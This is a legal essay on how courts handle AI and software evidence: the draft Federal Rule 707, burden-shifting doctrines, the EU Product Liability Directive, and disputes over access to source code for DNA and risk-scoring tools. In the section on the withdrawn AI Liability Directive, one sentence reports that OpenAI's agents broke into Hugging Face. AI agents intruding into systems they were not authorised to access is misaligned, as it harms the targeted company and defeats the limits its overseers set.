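The first draft of Rule 707 applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have been expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department was again the only opponent when the parent committee approved publication in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The advisory committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

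Most commentators thought the draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The draft applied only to output that resembled expert testimony, which would have exempted most printouts, but lawyers would still have had to argue about which ones. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise phrase, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

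The Justice Department objected that Rule 707 would serve little purpose. Judges can already exclude misleading evidence under Rule 403. But Rule 403 favours admission, because the danger of misleading the jury must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, and in practice the opponent has to argue that it does. Rule 707 would have required the proponent to prove reliability first. Bellin thinks the existing rules are adequate for most AI evidence, but agrees that they leave a gap when a lay witness reports a machine's conclusion.

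A few commentators called the rule premature because they saw no problem yet for it to solve. One witness at the January hearings had found no case in which a party offered conclusions from generative AI (which produces text or images) without an expert. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) welcomed the committee's attention to the subject but asked it to pause because the technology was changing so fast.

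The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association answered that the time was ripe. According to Furman's summary, they and many others said that parties already present AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Their argument is the stronger one. The search for cases covered generative AI, whereas facial recognition and similar tools have been in use for years. A search of court opinions also finds only disputes that someone raised and a judge wrote about. When a defendant pleads guilty after seeing a computer match, there is no ruling on its reliability, as many subpostmasters' pleas show. These points do not establish how common it is to present AI output without expert testimony.

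Even supporters of the rule's aim worried that it might let in more weak evidence. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) called the aim laudable but predicted "more unreliable testimony, not less". By setting out how to use AI output without an expert, the rule might encourage parties to dispense with experts, who cost money and can say damaging things under cross-examination. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right on that narrow point, since adding a test cannot make evidence legally easier to admit than having no test. The rule could still change behaviour if lawyers read it as permission to do without experts. The size of that effect would depend on what a party had to show in place of an expert. Some commentators wanted an expert to vouch for the system in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

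### The redraft of May 2026

The committee preferred a compromise. Its redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and keeps the four conditions and the "more likely than not" standard. Its most important addition ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice.

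Although the rule covers evidence offered without an expert, it requires one to satisfy the judge, normally before trial, that the output is reliable. The proponent may then put the output before the jury without calling the expert. In a draft note that would accompany the rule as guidance, the committee admits that this leaves the other side with nobody to cross-examine. It suggests that the judge consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

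"Explain how" does not mean that somebody must trace the computation, either. Under the note, if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, a court should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system learned and producing validation studies with a low error rate. That would probably become the normal route for a large neural network. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reported that Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, said at an earlier meeting that a machine no witness can explain may still be reliable, but that courts could not put it through "the traditional Daubert analysis".

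So the quality of the tests matters a great deal. Under the note, a judge would ask whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the system in conditions similar to those in the case. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, which is a low error rate for checking one traveller against one passport. If the police compare a photograph with two million faces, it produces about 20 false matches, and the jury may hear about only one.

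Narrowing the rule to AI addressed the complaint about printouts, but it probably also left out some software that has done serious harm. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans define. An insulin pump's model plainly fits that definition. Horizon probably would not, because it added up transactions, although its errors put people in prison. Roth's phrase would have been more likely to cover it.

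The committee did not recommend the redraft for adoption. It decided that the changes would require a second round of public comment, but declined to start one until technical experts had examined the text. The comment round that opened in August 2026 therefore left out Rule 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect. The rule-making calendar supports this estimate. If a version were published in August 2027, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, because the judiciary and the Supreme Court would still have to approve it and Congress would have time to object.

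### The Boston meeting

*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, describes the planned symposium as a way to decide whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were needed. The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the meeting opened with deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future.

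The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), assigns the burden differently from Rule 707. A party who alleges that a recording is fake must first produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI fabricated it. Only then must the proponent prove that the recording is more likely than not authentic. This is close to the English presumption about computers, and the committee's reason is similar. It does not want every party with a video to have to prove the video is real. The two problems arguably warrant different treatment, because a fake often leaves traces an outsider can find, such as inconsistent timestamps or a missing original file, whereas Furman's report describes the unreliability of an AI system as "buried in the program".

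It is also uncertain whether the deepfake rule is needed. Brinsa reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a recording as a deepfake. He adds that such a survey misses fakes that nobody questioned.

It is unclear what the committee decided about Rule 707 in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, which suggests that work on the redraft has slowed. Rule 707 is not in force, so a federal judge who faces AI output without an expert still has to use the older rules.

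### A re-run of the pump's model

Suppose the redraft were law and the insulin pump's developer wanted to show the jury a re-run of the night. The developer loads the version of the model it believes the pump was using and restores the internal state as well as it can. The readings between 1.40 and 2.20 are missing, so it draws a straight line from 82 down to 51, which puts glucose at about 63 when the pump delivered the four units. In the re-run, the model triggers no insulin delivery. The developer offers the printout through the technician who operated the test bench.

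The developer could fairly call this a product demonstration rather than expert opinion if it were offered only to show that this version of the model, given these inputs, orders nothing. But the developer wants the jury to conclude that the model did not disregard a low reading at 2.05, and an engineer who testified to that would need to satisfy Rule 702. American courts already require experiments that recreate an accident to be done under substantially similar conditions. Under Rule 707, the developer would ordinarily need an expert to justify each step of the inference from the bench test to what happened in the bedroom.

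The facts are the weakest step. The developer invented the crucial readings, and its re-run does not reproduce the delivery of four units, which is the one thing everyone agrees happened. The version, the state or the readings on the bench must therefore differ from those of that night. The developer will say the readings differ because the sensor sent a falsely high one. Running the model again with a reading of 190 might produce the four units, but that would show only that a falsely high reading could explain the dose. The bench also feeds readings straight into the model, so it cannot test whether the connecting software passed on an old value.

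Validation could help the developer if it covered nights like the patient's. The developer might replay 1,000 nights from other users and reproduce every dose on 990 of them, an error rate of 1 percent. But if 40 of the 1,000 nights had gaps in the readings and all ten failures were among them, the error rate for nights with gaps, like the patient's, would be 25 percent. Under the note, the judge would also consider whether anyone independent had evaluated the system and whether the patient's side had access to it. Defendants have fought over such access in cases about DNA software.

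On these facts, a judge should exclude the re-run as proof of what happened at 2.05. The developer could still call an engineer to present the narrower demonstration and answer questions about it. The patient would face the same demands. If her expert used an AI tool to search the weights for a component that suppresses night-time lows, she would have to show that the tool was reliable. Whether any such finding could meet that standard is a separate question.

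Excluding the re-run would not win her the case. She still has the burden of persuasion, so she can lose even if the developer proves nothing. The rule has much more force against a prosecutor whose only evidence of identity is a facial recognition match, because the prosecutor cannot prove the charge without it. A developer defending a claim rarely depends on its own system's output in that way. Rule 707 would control what the developer may show the jury, but the burden of persuasion would still determine who loses if nobody can establish what the model did.

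## The view that the burden should shift when the evidence is out of reach

A third view is that the developer should bear the loss in at least some cases where nobody can establish what the insulin pump's model did. On this view, a party should not win merely because it is the only one that could know the facts. The developer trained the model and decided what the pump would record. Under the default rule, the less the pump records, the harder it is for anyone to prove a claim against the developer.

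Most supporters would still require an injured person to prove certain facts within her reach, after which the developer must deal with the rest. Courts made such rules long before AI. The rules differ in what the claimant must show first and in which burden then shifts.

### A falling barrel and an unconscious patient

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He could not say who had dropped it or how. The court allowed his claim anyway, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody was careless. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The usual American version applies when the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control of its cause, and the injured person did not contribute to it.

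In most American states, meeting those conditions only allows the claimant's case to go to the jury, which may infer negligence but does not have to. California makes the doctrine a Thayer presumption, so the defendant must produce some evidence but the claimant keeps the burden of persuasion. English courts also leave that burden with the claimant.

California's Supreme Court stretched the doctrine in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, and none of them had controlled everything that happened. The court held that everyone who had been in charge of him could be called on to explain the injury. At the retrial they testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused it. The judge still found against them, and an appeal court upheld the decision,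 although some of them had very probably done nothing wrong.

The pump patient was asleep too, but two of the usual conditions are hard for her to meet. Another company made the sensor, and she was wearing it, so the developer did not have exclusive control. And while jurors know from ordinary life that barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless, they don't know how often a glucose sensor misreads without anybody being careless. *Ybarra* might help if she sued the sensor's maker as well, though many American courts have refused to extend it beyond operating theatres.

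### A manufacturer that must justify its design

*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, decided by the same court in 1978, moved the burden of persuasion itself. Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and a falling piece of timber hit him. He blamed the loader's design, which had no outriggers (stabilising legs) or protective roof. The court held that a design was defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Even if the design passed that test, once the claimant proved that it had caused the injury, the manufacturer had to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks, taking into account the feasibility and cost of a safer design. The court reasoned that most of the evidence on that question was "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". Few other states followed, and most require the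 claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Under *Barker*, the patient must first prove that the pump's design caused her seizure. If the feature she attacks is a learned tendency to discount night-time lows, she is back with the claim she cannot prove. She would do better to attack something visible from outside. Suppose the pump can give a sleeping person four units on the strength of one sensor reading, with no alarm and no second check. That contributed to the seizure whether the model, the connecting software or the sensor went wrong, and the developer would have to justify it. (Federal law bars many state claims against approved medical devices, so a real patient might never get that far.)

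### Pay supplements that nobody could explain

The closest precedent for a rule for AI comes from a Danish pay dispute. Danfoss, a manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not how much each criterion had contributed. A union produced figures for 157 employees in which the men earned nearly 7 percent more on average. In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees.

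Danfoss's pay supplements resembled a scoring program in that people could see the result but not the weight given to each input. The claimant had to show only that the system was opaque and that outcomes differed, not how the employer had reached any figure. American disparate-impact law also starts from a difference in outcomes. EU equality law now has a general version of the rule that covers some services as well as jobs. A woman who suspects that a lender's program used her postcode as a stand-in for her ethnic origin could invoke it, but she would need outcome figures for many applicants, which the lender holds.

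*Meister* (2012) concerned a complete refusal to provide information. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice for the same job at a German company. It rejected her both times without an interview, gave no reasons and would not say whether it had hired somebody else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information. But a national court could count a complete refusal, along with her evident qualifications for the job, among the facts from which to presume discrimination. The German labour court then found the indications too weak and dismissed her claim. Counting a refusal as only one factor is therefore a weak deterrent, and an employer with something to hide might still prefer to refuse.

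### What the patient must prove under the new EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the most developed version of this view. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. Article 10, on proof, starts from the traditional rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

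She also does not have to prove how the model works. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A pump that cannot handle known sensor errors might be defective even if its model used every reading it received.

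The definition of a component may matter even more. It covers any item connected to a product, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective component connected within its control, which includes connections it authorises or consents to. So if the developer approved the other company's sensor for use with its pump, it may not be able to defend itself by blaming the sensor. It would have to pay for the harm the defective sensor caused and then try to recover the money from the sensor's maker. The developer could still argue that a sensor is not defective if it misreads only occasionally and within the error stated in its manual. Even so, the developer might now be the defendant under all three explanations of what happened that night, and the court would then not need to choose between them.

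### Disclosure, and three ways to presume a defect

Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The patient should pass that test easily, because the readings on either side of the gap show her glucose falling and the pump gave her four units of insulin during the gap.

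A disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets and can protect them. How much code and which weights a court should order disclosed is itself disputed. The court may also require evidence in an easily understood form. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this can mean compiling or classifying material rather than just delivering files, and that Belgium's government accepts that the duty goes beyond existing Belgian law. The developer can also request disclosure from the patient, such as the patient's phone and the sensor, which may have stored some readings of its own.

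If the defendant fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption is much harsher than *Meister*, where refusal was one factor among several, and firmer than an adverse inference, which a jury may decline to draw. It is harder to apply to the missing readings. If they never reached the developer's servers, the developer has nothing to disclose. If its staff deleted them before the claimant sued, they are arguably no longer "at the defendant's disposal", and she might have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence.

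A court must also presume a defect when the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that amendments have delayed a core part of that Act. The pump did keep logs, so the patient would have to show that they fell short of a requirement already in force, perhaps because a dropped connection could leave a gap in the glucose readings.

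The remaining trigger is an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. It resembles *res ipsa loquitur* and has the same weakness here. Giving four units to a sleeping woman whose glucose was about 63 looks like a malfunction, but if the sensor had reported 190, the pump may have responded correctly to that reading.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a seizure from low glucose is typical of a pump that gives unneeded insulin. It is less clear whether this presumption applies when the defect was itself only presumed. Svensk Försäkring, the Swedish insurers' association, objected to a Swedish draft that seemed to let claimants combine the two presumptions freely. The association reads the directive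 as allowing the combination only in cases of special difficulty. That reading has some logic, because a court that has presumed a defect after the developer withheld documents does not know what the defect is, and so cannot easily say what harm would be typical of it. But it also means that when a developer refuses to open its files, the claimant may still have to prove that the defect caused her injury.

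### When disclosure isn't enough

Article 10(4) covers a claimant who has received the files but still cannot prove her case. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Recital 48 explains how this should apply to AI. Its examples of complexity include innovative medical devices, machine learning, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She should argue that the difficulty is excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain what about the AI system causes it. The defendant may contest all of this. A neural network in an insulin pump fits these examples about as well as any product could, though recitals only guide the interpretation of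 a directive and are not themselves binding.

The word "likely" is harder, because the directive does not define it and ordinary standards of proof differ from country to country. A German judge must normally be practically certain, while in Ireland more likely than not is enough. Take the earlier illustrative figures of 45 percent for the model, 20 percent for the connecting software and 35 percent for the sensor, and assume that the developer is not liable for the sensor. The chance of a defect in the developer's product is then 65 percent. In Germany that would fall well short of ordinary proof, but it looks "likely", so the presumption would save her claim. In Ireland she would have won without the presumption.

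If "likely" means more than 50 percent, the rule adds almost nothing in a country with the Irish standard, because anyone who meets its condition has already proved the case. If it means something less, a claimant there could trigger the presumption with an explanation that is probably wrong. Recital 48 lowers the requirement because national standards often call for a high degree of probability, which suggests that the rule is aimed at the German problem, but it gives no figure for "likely".

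### What the developer can still prove

The defendant may rebut each of these presumptions. The directive does not state how strong the rebuttal must be, which leaves open the question Thayer and Morgan disputed. German procedure normally requires a party facing a statutory presumption to prove the opposite to the full standard of proof. A developer there would lose if the chance of a defect were 65 percent, and would still lose if new evidence lowered it to 30 percent. Recital 48 describes the aim as a fair apportionment of risk that avoids reversing the burden of proof, but for a German defendant in this position, the effect would be hard to distinguish from a reversal.

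The pump's developer could show that the connecting software rejects any value more than a few minutes old. It could also replay thousands of complete nights, including sudden lows, and show that the model responded to them. Best of all, it could recover the missing readings from the sensor.

The manufacturer also has some defences that it must prove itself. It is usually not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product reached the market, but it cannot use that defence when the cause is software, or a missing safety update, within its control. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer's claim that nobody can read a neural network's weights seems a weak basis for this defence if a bench test with falling night-time readings would have exposed the fault, because the defence depends on whether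 anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether they could have explained it. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Which countries and which pumps

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its act in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), bringing the total to at least four of the 27. The Netherlands and Slovakia then had bills in parliament. France, Ireland and Austria had not published drafts, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no visible progress.

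Sweden's new product liability law is nearly finished. The parliamentary committee backed the bill in November with a starting date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). An earlier government draft, Regeringen's *En ny produktansvarslag*, had proposed 9 December.

Late implementation matters to claimants because a directive binds states, not private companies. A patient in a country without an implementing law could not invoke Article 10 directly against the developer. The judge would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the patient might have a separate claim against the state.

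The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Products people already have at home stay under the old rules, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) explains. It is less clear which rules apply when a pump sold in 2025 receives a new model through an update in 2027. No court has yet applied the new presumptions, and a high court probably won't for years, because injuries, lawsuits and appeals have to come first.

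### The directive that Brussels withdrew

The Product Liability Directive leaves out many people who might have a dispute over an AI system. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property or loss of private data, so a refused loan is not covered. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive. The Council of the EU described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI.

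The proposal would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the claimant had filed suit, if her claim was plausible and the holder of the evidence had already refused to give it to her. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If the claimant proved the defendant's fault and proved that the system's output caused the damage, the court would also have presumed that the fault had influenced the output, as long as that was reasonably likely.

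For the pump, she might have shown that the developer trained the model on records with hardly any night-time lows, in breach of the AI Act's rules on training data. The court could then have presumed that this breach led to the four units. That presumption is a causal claim about what happened inside the system, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't address such claims in those terms. For high-risk systems, however, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

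An injured patient loses little from the withdrawal, because she can already claim without proving fault. The loan applicant and companies lose more. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, in the summer of 2026. Because it is a company, Hugging Face cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, however strong its evidence.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for its return, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Discontent extended beyond the left. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists the Christian Democrat Axel Voss among members who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents. Kokalari's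 answer doesn't quite address their complaint, because the AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines but doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages or any help in proving one.

### Showing what is likely without the evidence

The obvious objection to Article 10(4) is that the patient may need the missing evidence even to show that a defect is likely. Cen and colleagues found the same circular problem at an earlier stage of the case, in requests for access.

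The directive loosens it in part by requiring less evidence for disclosure than for the presumption. A patient can get disclosure by showing that her claim is plausible, then use the disclosed material to help show likelihood. Some of that material will concern other people's pumps, but it can still help her. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that a device from a group with a potential defect could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning suits software well, because every pump running the same version has the same weights. If the developer's records show that the model failed to respond to sudden lows on 40 other nights, the patient has good evidence about her own pump, though she still has to connect the fault to her seizure.

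This does not help with a fault that depends on something rare, such as an internal state that only her pump reached. If the disclosed records show no pattern and the crucial readings are gone, she has little evidence beyond the timing of the dose. Supporters of the view have to accept that some people with good claims will fail at this point. Removing the likelihood requirement would help those people, but it would also make the developer disprove every claim that anyone found plausible.

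### Paying for faults that never existed

Developers have the opposite complaint, because some of them will pay damages for defects that never existed, just as some of the nurses and doctors in *Ybarra* presumably paid for negligence they didn't commit.

They are right, and a little arithmetic shows how often. Suppose 1,000 cases reach German courts, each with a 65 percent chance of a defect, and no developer can rebut the presumption. If those chances are accurate, 650 of the pumps were defective and 350 were not. Under the ordinary standard, all 1,000 patients would lose, 650 of them wrongly. Under the presumption, all the developers would pay, 350 of them wrongly. The number of mistakes falls by almost half. But if courts accepted 30 percent as "likely", developers would pay wrongly in 700 cases, and leaving the burden on the patients would have produced only 300 mistakes. So the objection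 has most force against a loose reading of "likely". (Counting mistakes this way also treats the two kinds as equally bad, which many people would dispute.)

Supporters reply that developers can protect themselves by keeping better records. The pump's developer chose to store every dose time on the device but not the glucose readings, which would have taken up very little memory. With those readings and the model's internal state, the developer could have rerun the model on that night's inputs. A rule that holds developers responsible for gaps in the log gives them a reason to close those gaps, whereas patients can't change what the device records. This is a good argument where a record could have been kept.

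This view works less well for facts that no record would settle. With a complete log, both sides might agree that the model gave four units on a reading of 55 and still be unable to find out why. The developer would then be hiding nothing and would know hardly more than the patient. The principle that a party should not win because only it can know the facts does not cover a fact that nobody can know. Anyone who still wants the developer to pay needs a reason that does not depend on who has the evidence. There may be good ones, such as that the developer chose to sell a product it could not explain, or that it can insure against the loss more easily.

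### One pump in different courts

Businesses also fear that the same product will be presumed defective in one country and not in another. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Swedish and Finnish drafts both dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there might need to show only difficulty. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its text, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether these drafts comply.

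National courts can refer such questions to the Court of Justice, and the directive requires states to publish their appeal judgments, which the Commission must collect in a public database. Vague standards are also common in this field. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" without a definition that settles every case, although early defendants bore the expense of working out what it required.

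For the pump, the missing word may not matter much, because recital 48 practically describes the product and a court could easily find the difficulty excessive. "Likely" leaves more room for disagreement. Two courts could agree on a 45 percent chance that the model disregarded the low readings, and one could presume a defect while the other dismissed the claim.

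## The view that the challenger should be let inside the system

The pump patient might not need a presumption if her own expert could examine the model. A presumption decides who pays when nobody can tell what happened, and the examination might reveal that. On this view, the developer must first give her access to the system, but she keeps the burden of persuasion and may still lose. Supporters rely heavily on what outsiders have found when a court let them inspect a system.

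### What inspectors have found

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing DNA from several people. Programs like it report a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. By the time a federal judge ordered the office to produce FST's source code, the program had been through several validation studies and prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases.

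In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, recounted that FST's code contained a step that appeared in no manual or published study. FST compares DNA at a set of places on the genome called loci. If the variants found at a locus were so common that their frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped that locus without notifying the user. Almost anyone's DNA would fit there, so the locus is weak evidence, but weak evidence accumulates because the program multiplies the ratios from all the loci. Suppose the informative loci give a combined ratio of 1,000, and four weak ones each give 0.7, slightly in the suspect's favour. Including the weak loci would lower the ratio from 1,000 to 240. The court found that FST had been overestimating the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office phased the program out.

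People suing Toyota had experts examine its engine software after a government inquiry had cleared it. In 2007 Jean Bookout's Camry sped off an Oklahoma highway and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger. Other drivers had reported similar acceleration, and in 2011 a federal inquiry found no electronic cause. NASA engineers had studied the source code for some months as part of that inquiry. The plaintiffs' experts then spent more than a year studying it in a guarded room. One of them, Michael Barr, told the jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task controlling the throttle and leave the throttle open. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Nobody proved that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, since that would leave no trace. The experts could show from the code only that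 such a failure was possible, and the jurors inferred the rest from evidence about the crash.

An inspection can end well for the developer, even when it finds errors. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court made Draeger disclose the source code of its Alcotest breathalyser. Outside reviewers found errors, including two that affected how prosecutors had used the results. The court ordered corrections and, subject to conditions, accepted the machine as reliable.

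Inspectors may also learn that something is missing. Idaho used a statistical tool to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and it cut some budgets without explanation. Cen and colleagues report that in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the state had to hand over the training data and the formula. The claimants also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, and learned that the state had never run any. According to *Position* (Rane, 2025), the tool was built on only 733 records, after its makers discarded more than half of the data. The state estimated that 15 percent of people would get too small a budget.

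Lawyers and scholars tend to retell the inspections that found something, so these cases are not a fair sample. Testing, as well as reading code, can find such faults. Two computer scientists told the New Jersey court that an error in STRmix, another DNA program, had affected 60 criminal cases. The court accepted that testing had first revealed the program's errors.

### One program, two courts

TrueAllele, a commercial competitor of those programs, has about 170,000 lines of source code. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had never shown the code to an outsider when courts in California and then New Jersey considered whether it had to.

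Martell Chubbs was accused of a 1977 murder in Long Beach, California. One laboratory calculated that about one African American in 10,000 would match the main DNA profile from the victim's body. A computer program, TrueAllele, calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer, who said that DNA was the only evidence against Chubbs, asked for the program's code. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to disclose it and offered a protective order limiting who could see the code and what they could do with it. The prosecution still refused, so the judge excluded TrueAllele's results.

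In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal overruled him. It held that disclosure, even under a protective order, required a "prima facie, particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary. A defence expert had sworn that the analysis could not be fully checked without the code, but he had not explained how he would use it or what it might reveal. The court added that the lawyer evidently understood TrueAllele's method, which weakened her claim to need more. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, according to Cybergenetics (2022).

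The court in *Pickett* reached the opposite result. Corey Pickett faced trial for a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele had linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. The New Jersey court applied a similar test, also requiring a particularised need, but the outcomes differed mostly because of what the defence could show. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had read the code of FST and STRmix. He set out in 24 pages what he wanted and how he would test it, and he could point to faults that outsiders had found in comparable programs.

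The court was also unimpressed by the evidence that TrueAllele worked. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, was an author of six of the seven published in journals. The prosecution cited many rulings from other states, which the court called a "house of cards" because later judges had relied on a 2012 decision based on two studies by Perlin.

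The prosecution's better argument was that the field's guidelines call for testing, not for reading code. That would be hard to answer for a breathalyser, whose readings can be checked against a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check that the program points to the right ones, but it can't check whether a ratio should be a quintillion or a billion. Slides by Cybergenetics list nine methods applied to the Chubbs data, all of which favoured the prosecution, with ratios from 10,000 to 1.6 quintillion. Reading TrueAllele's code would not reveal the right figure either, since experts disagree about how to model a mixed sample, but it would show which modelling choices are built into the program and whether the code implements them correctly.

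Most courts have sided with California. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the defence fought for source code, and courts refused it in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference. State courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under *Frye* and in all three under *Daubert*, although judges applying *Daubert* consider whether the method has been tested. The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than 21 independent judgments would be, because they concern one product and many of the judges relied on one another's decisions. An appeal court also ordered a trial judge to refuse access to another program, STRmix, in a 2018 case summarised in Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*. The three courts that granted access to TrueAllele's source code were among the more recent, and in each case the defence cited errors found in a review of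 similar software.

### Scores that people could not check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Before his sentencing, a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk of reoffending, and its developer would not disclose how it weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that he had been treated fairly, because he could dispute the score and check the facts used to calculate it, and because studies elsewhere had found the tool reasonably accurate. The court also required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin.

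The warning is honest, but a defendant can do little with it. Loomis could have checked his inputs for errors, such as an arrest that never happened, but he could not have learned whether his score reflected his own record or something he shared with a group. Learning that requires changing one input at a time or comparing many defendants.

More access doesn't always solve the problem. Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed some of those who did badly. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, yet could not reproduce a single score, because each one depended on the data of every other teacher. The judge reasoned that if secret scores deny people a fair process, the remedy is to stop using them, so he did not order the company to reveal more. The district later agreed not to dismiss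 teachers over scores that nobody could verify. That remedy suits a government that can decide some other way, but it would not help a woman whom a pump has already injured.

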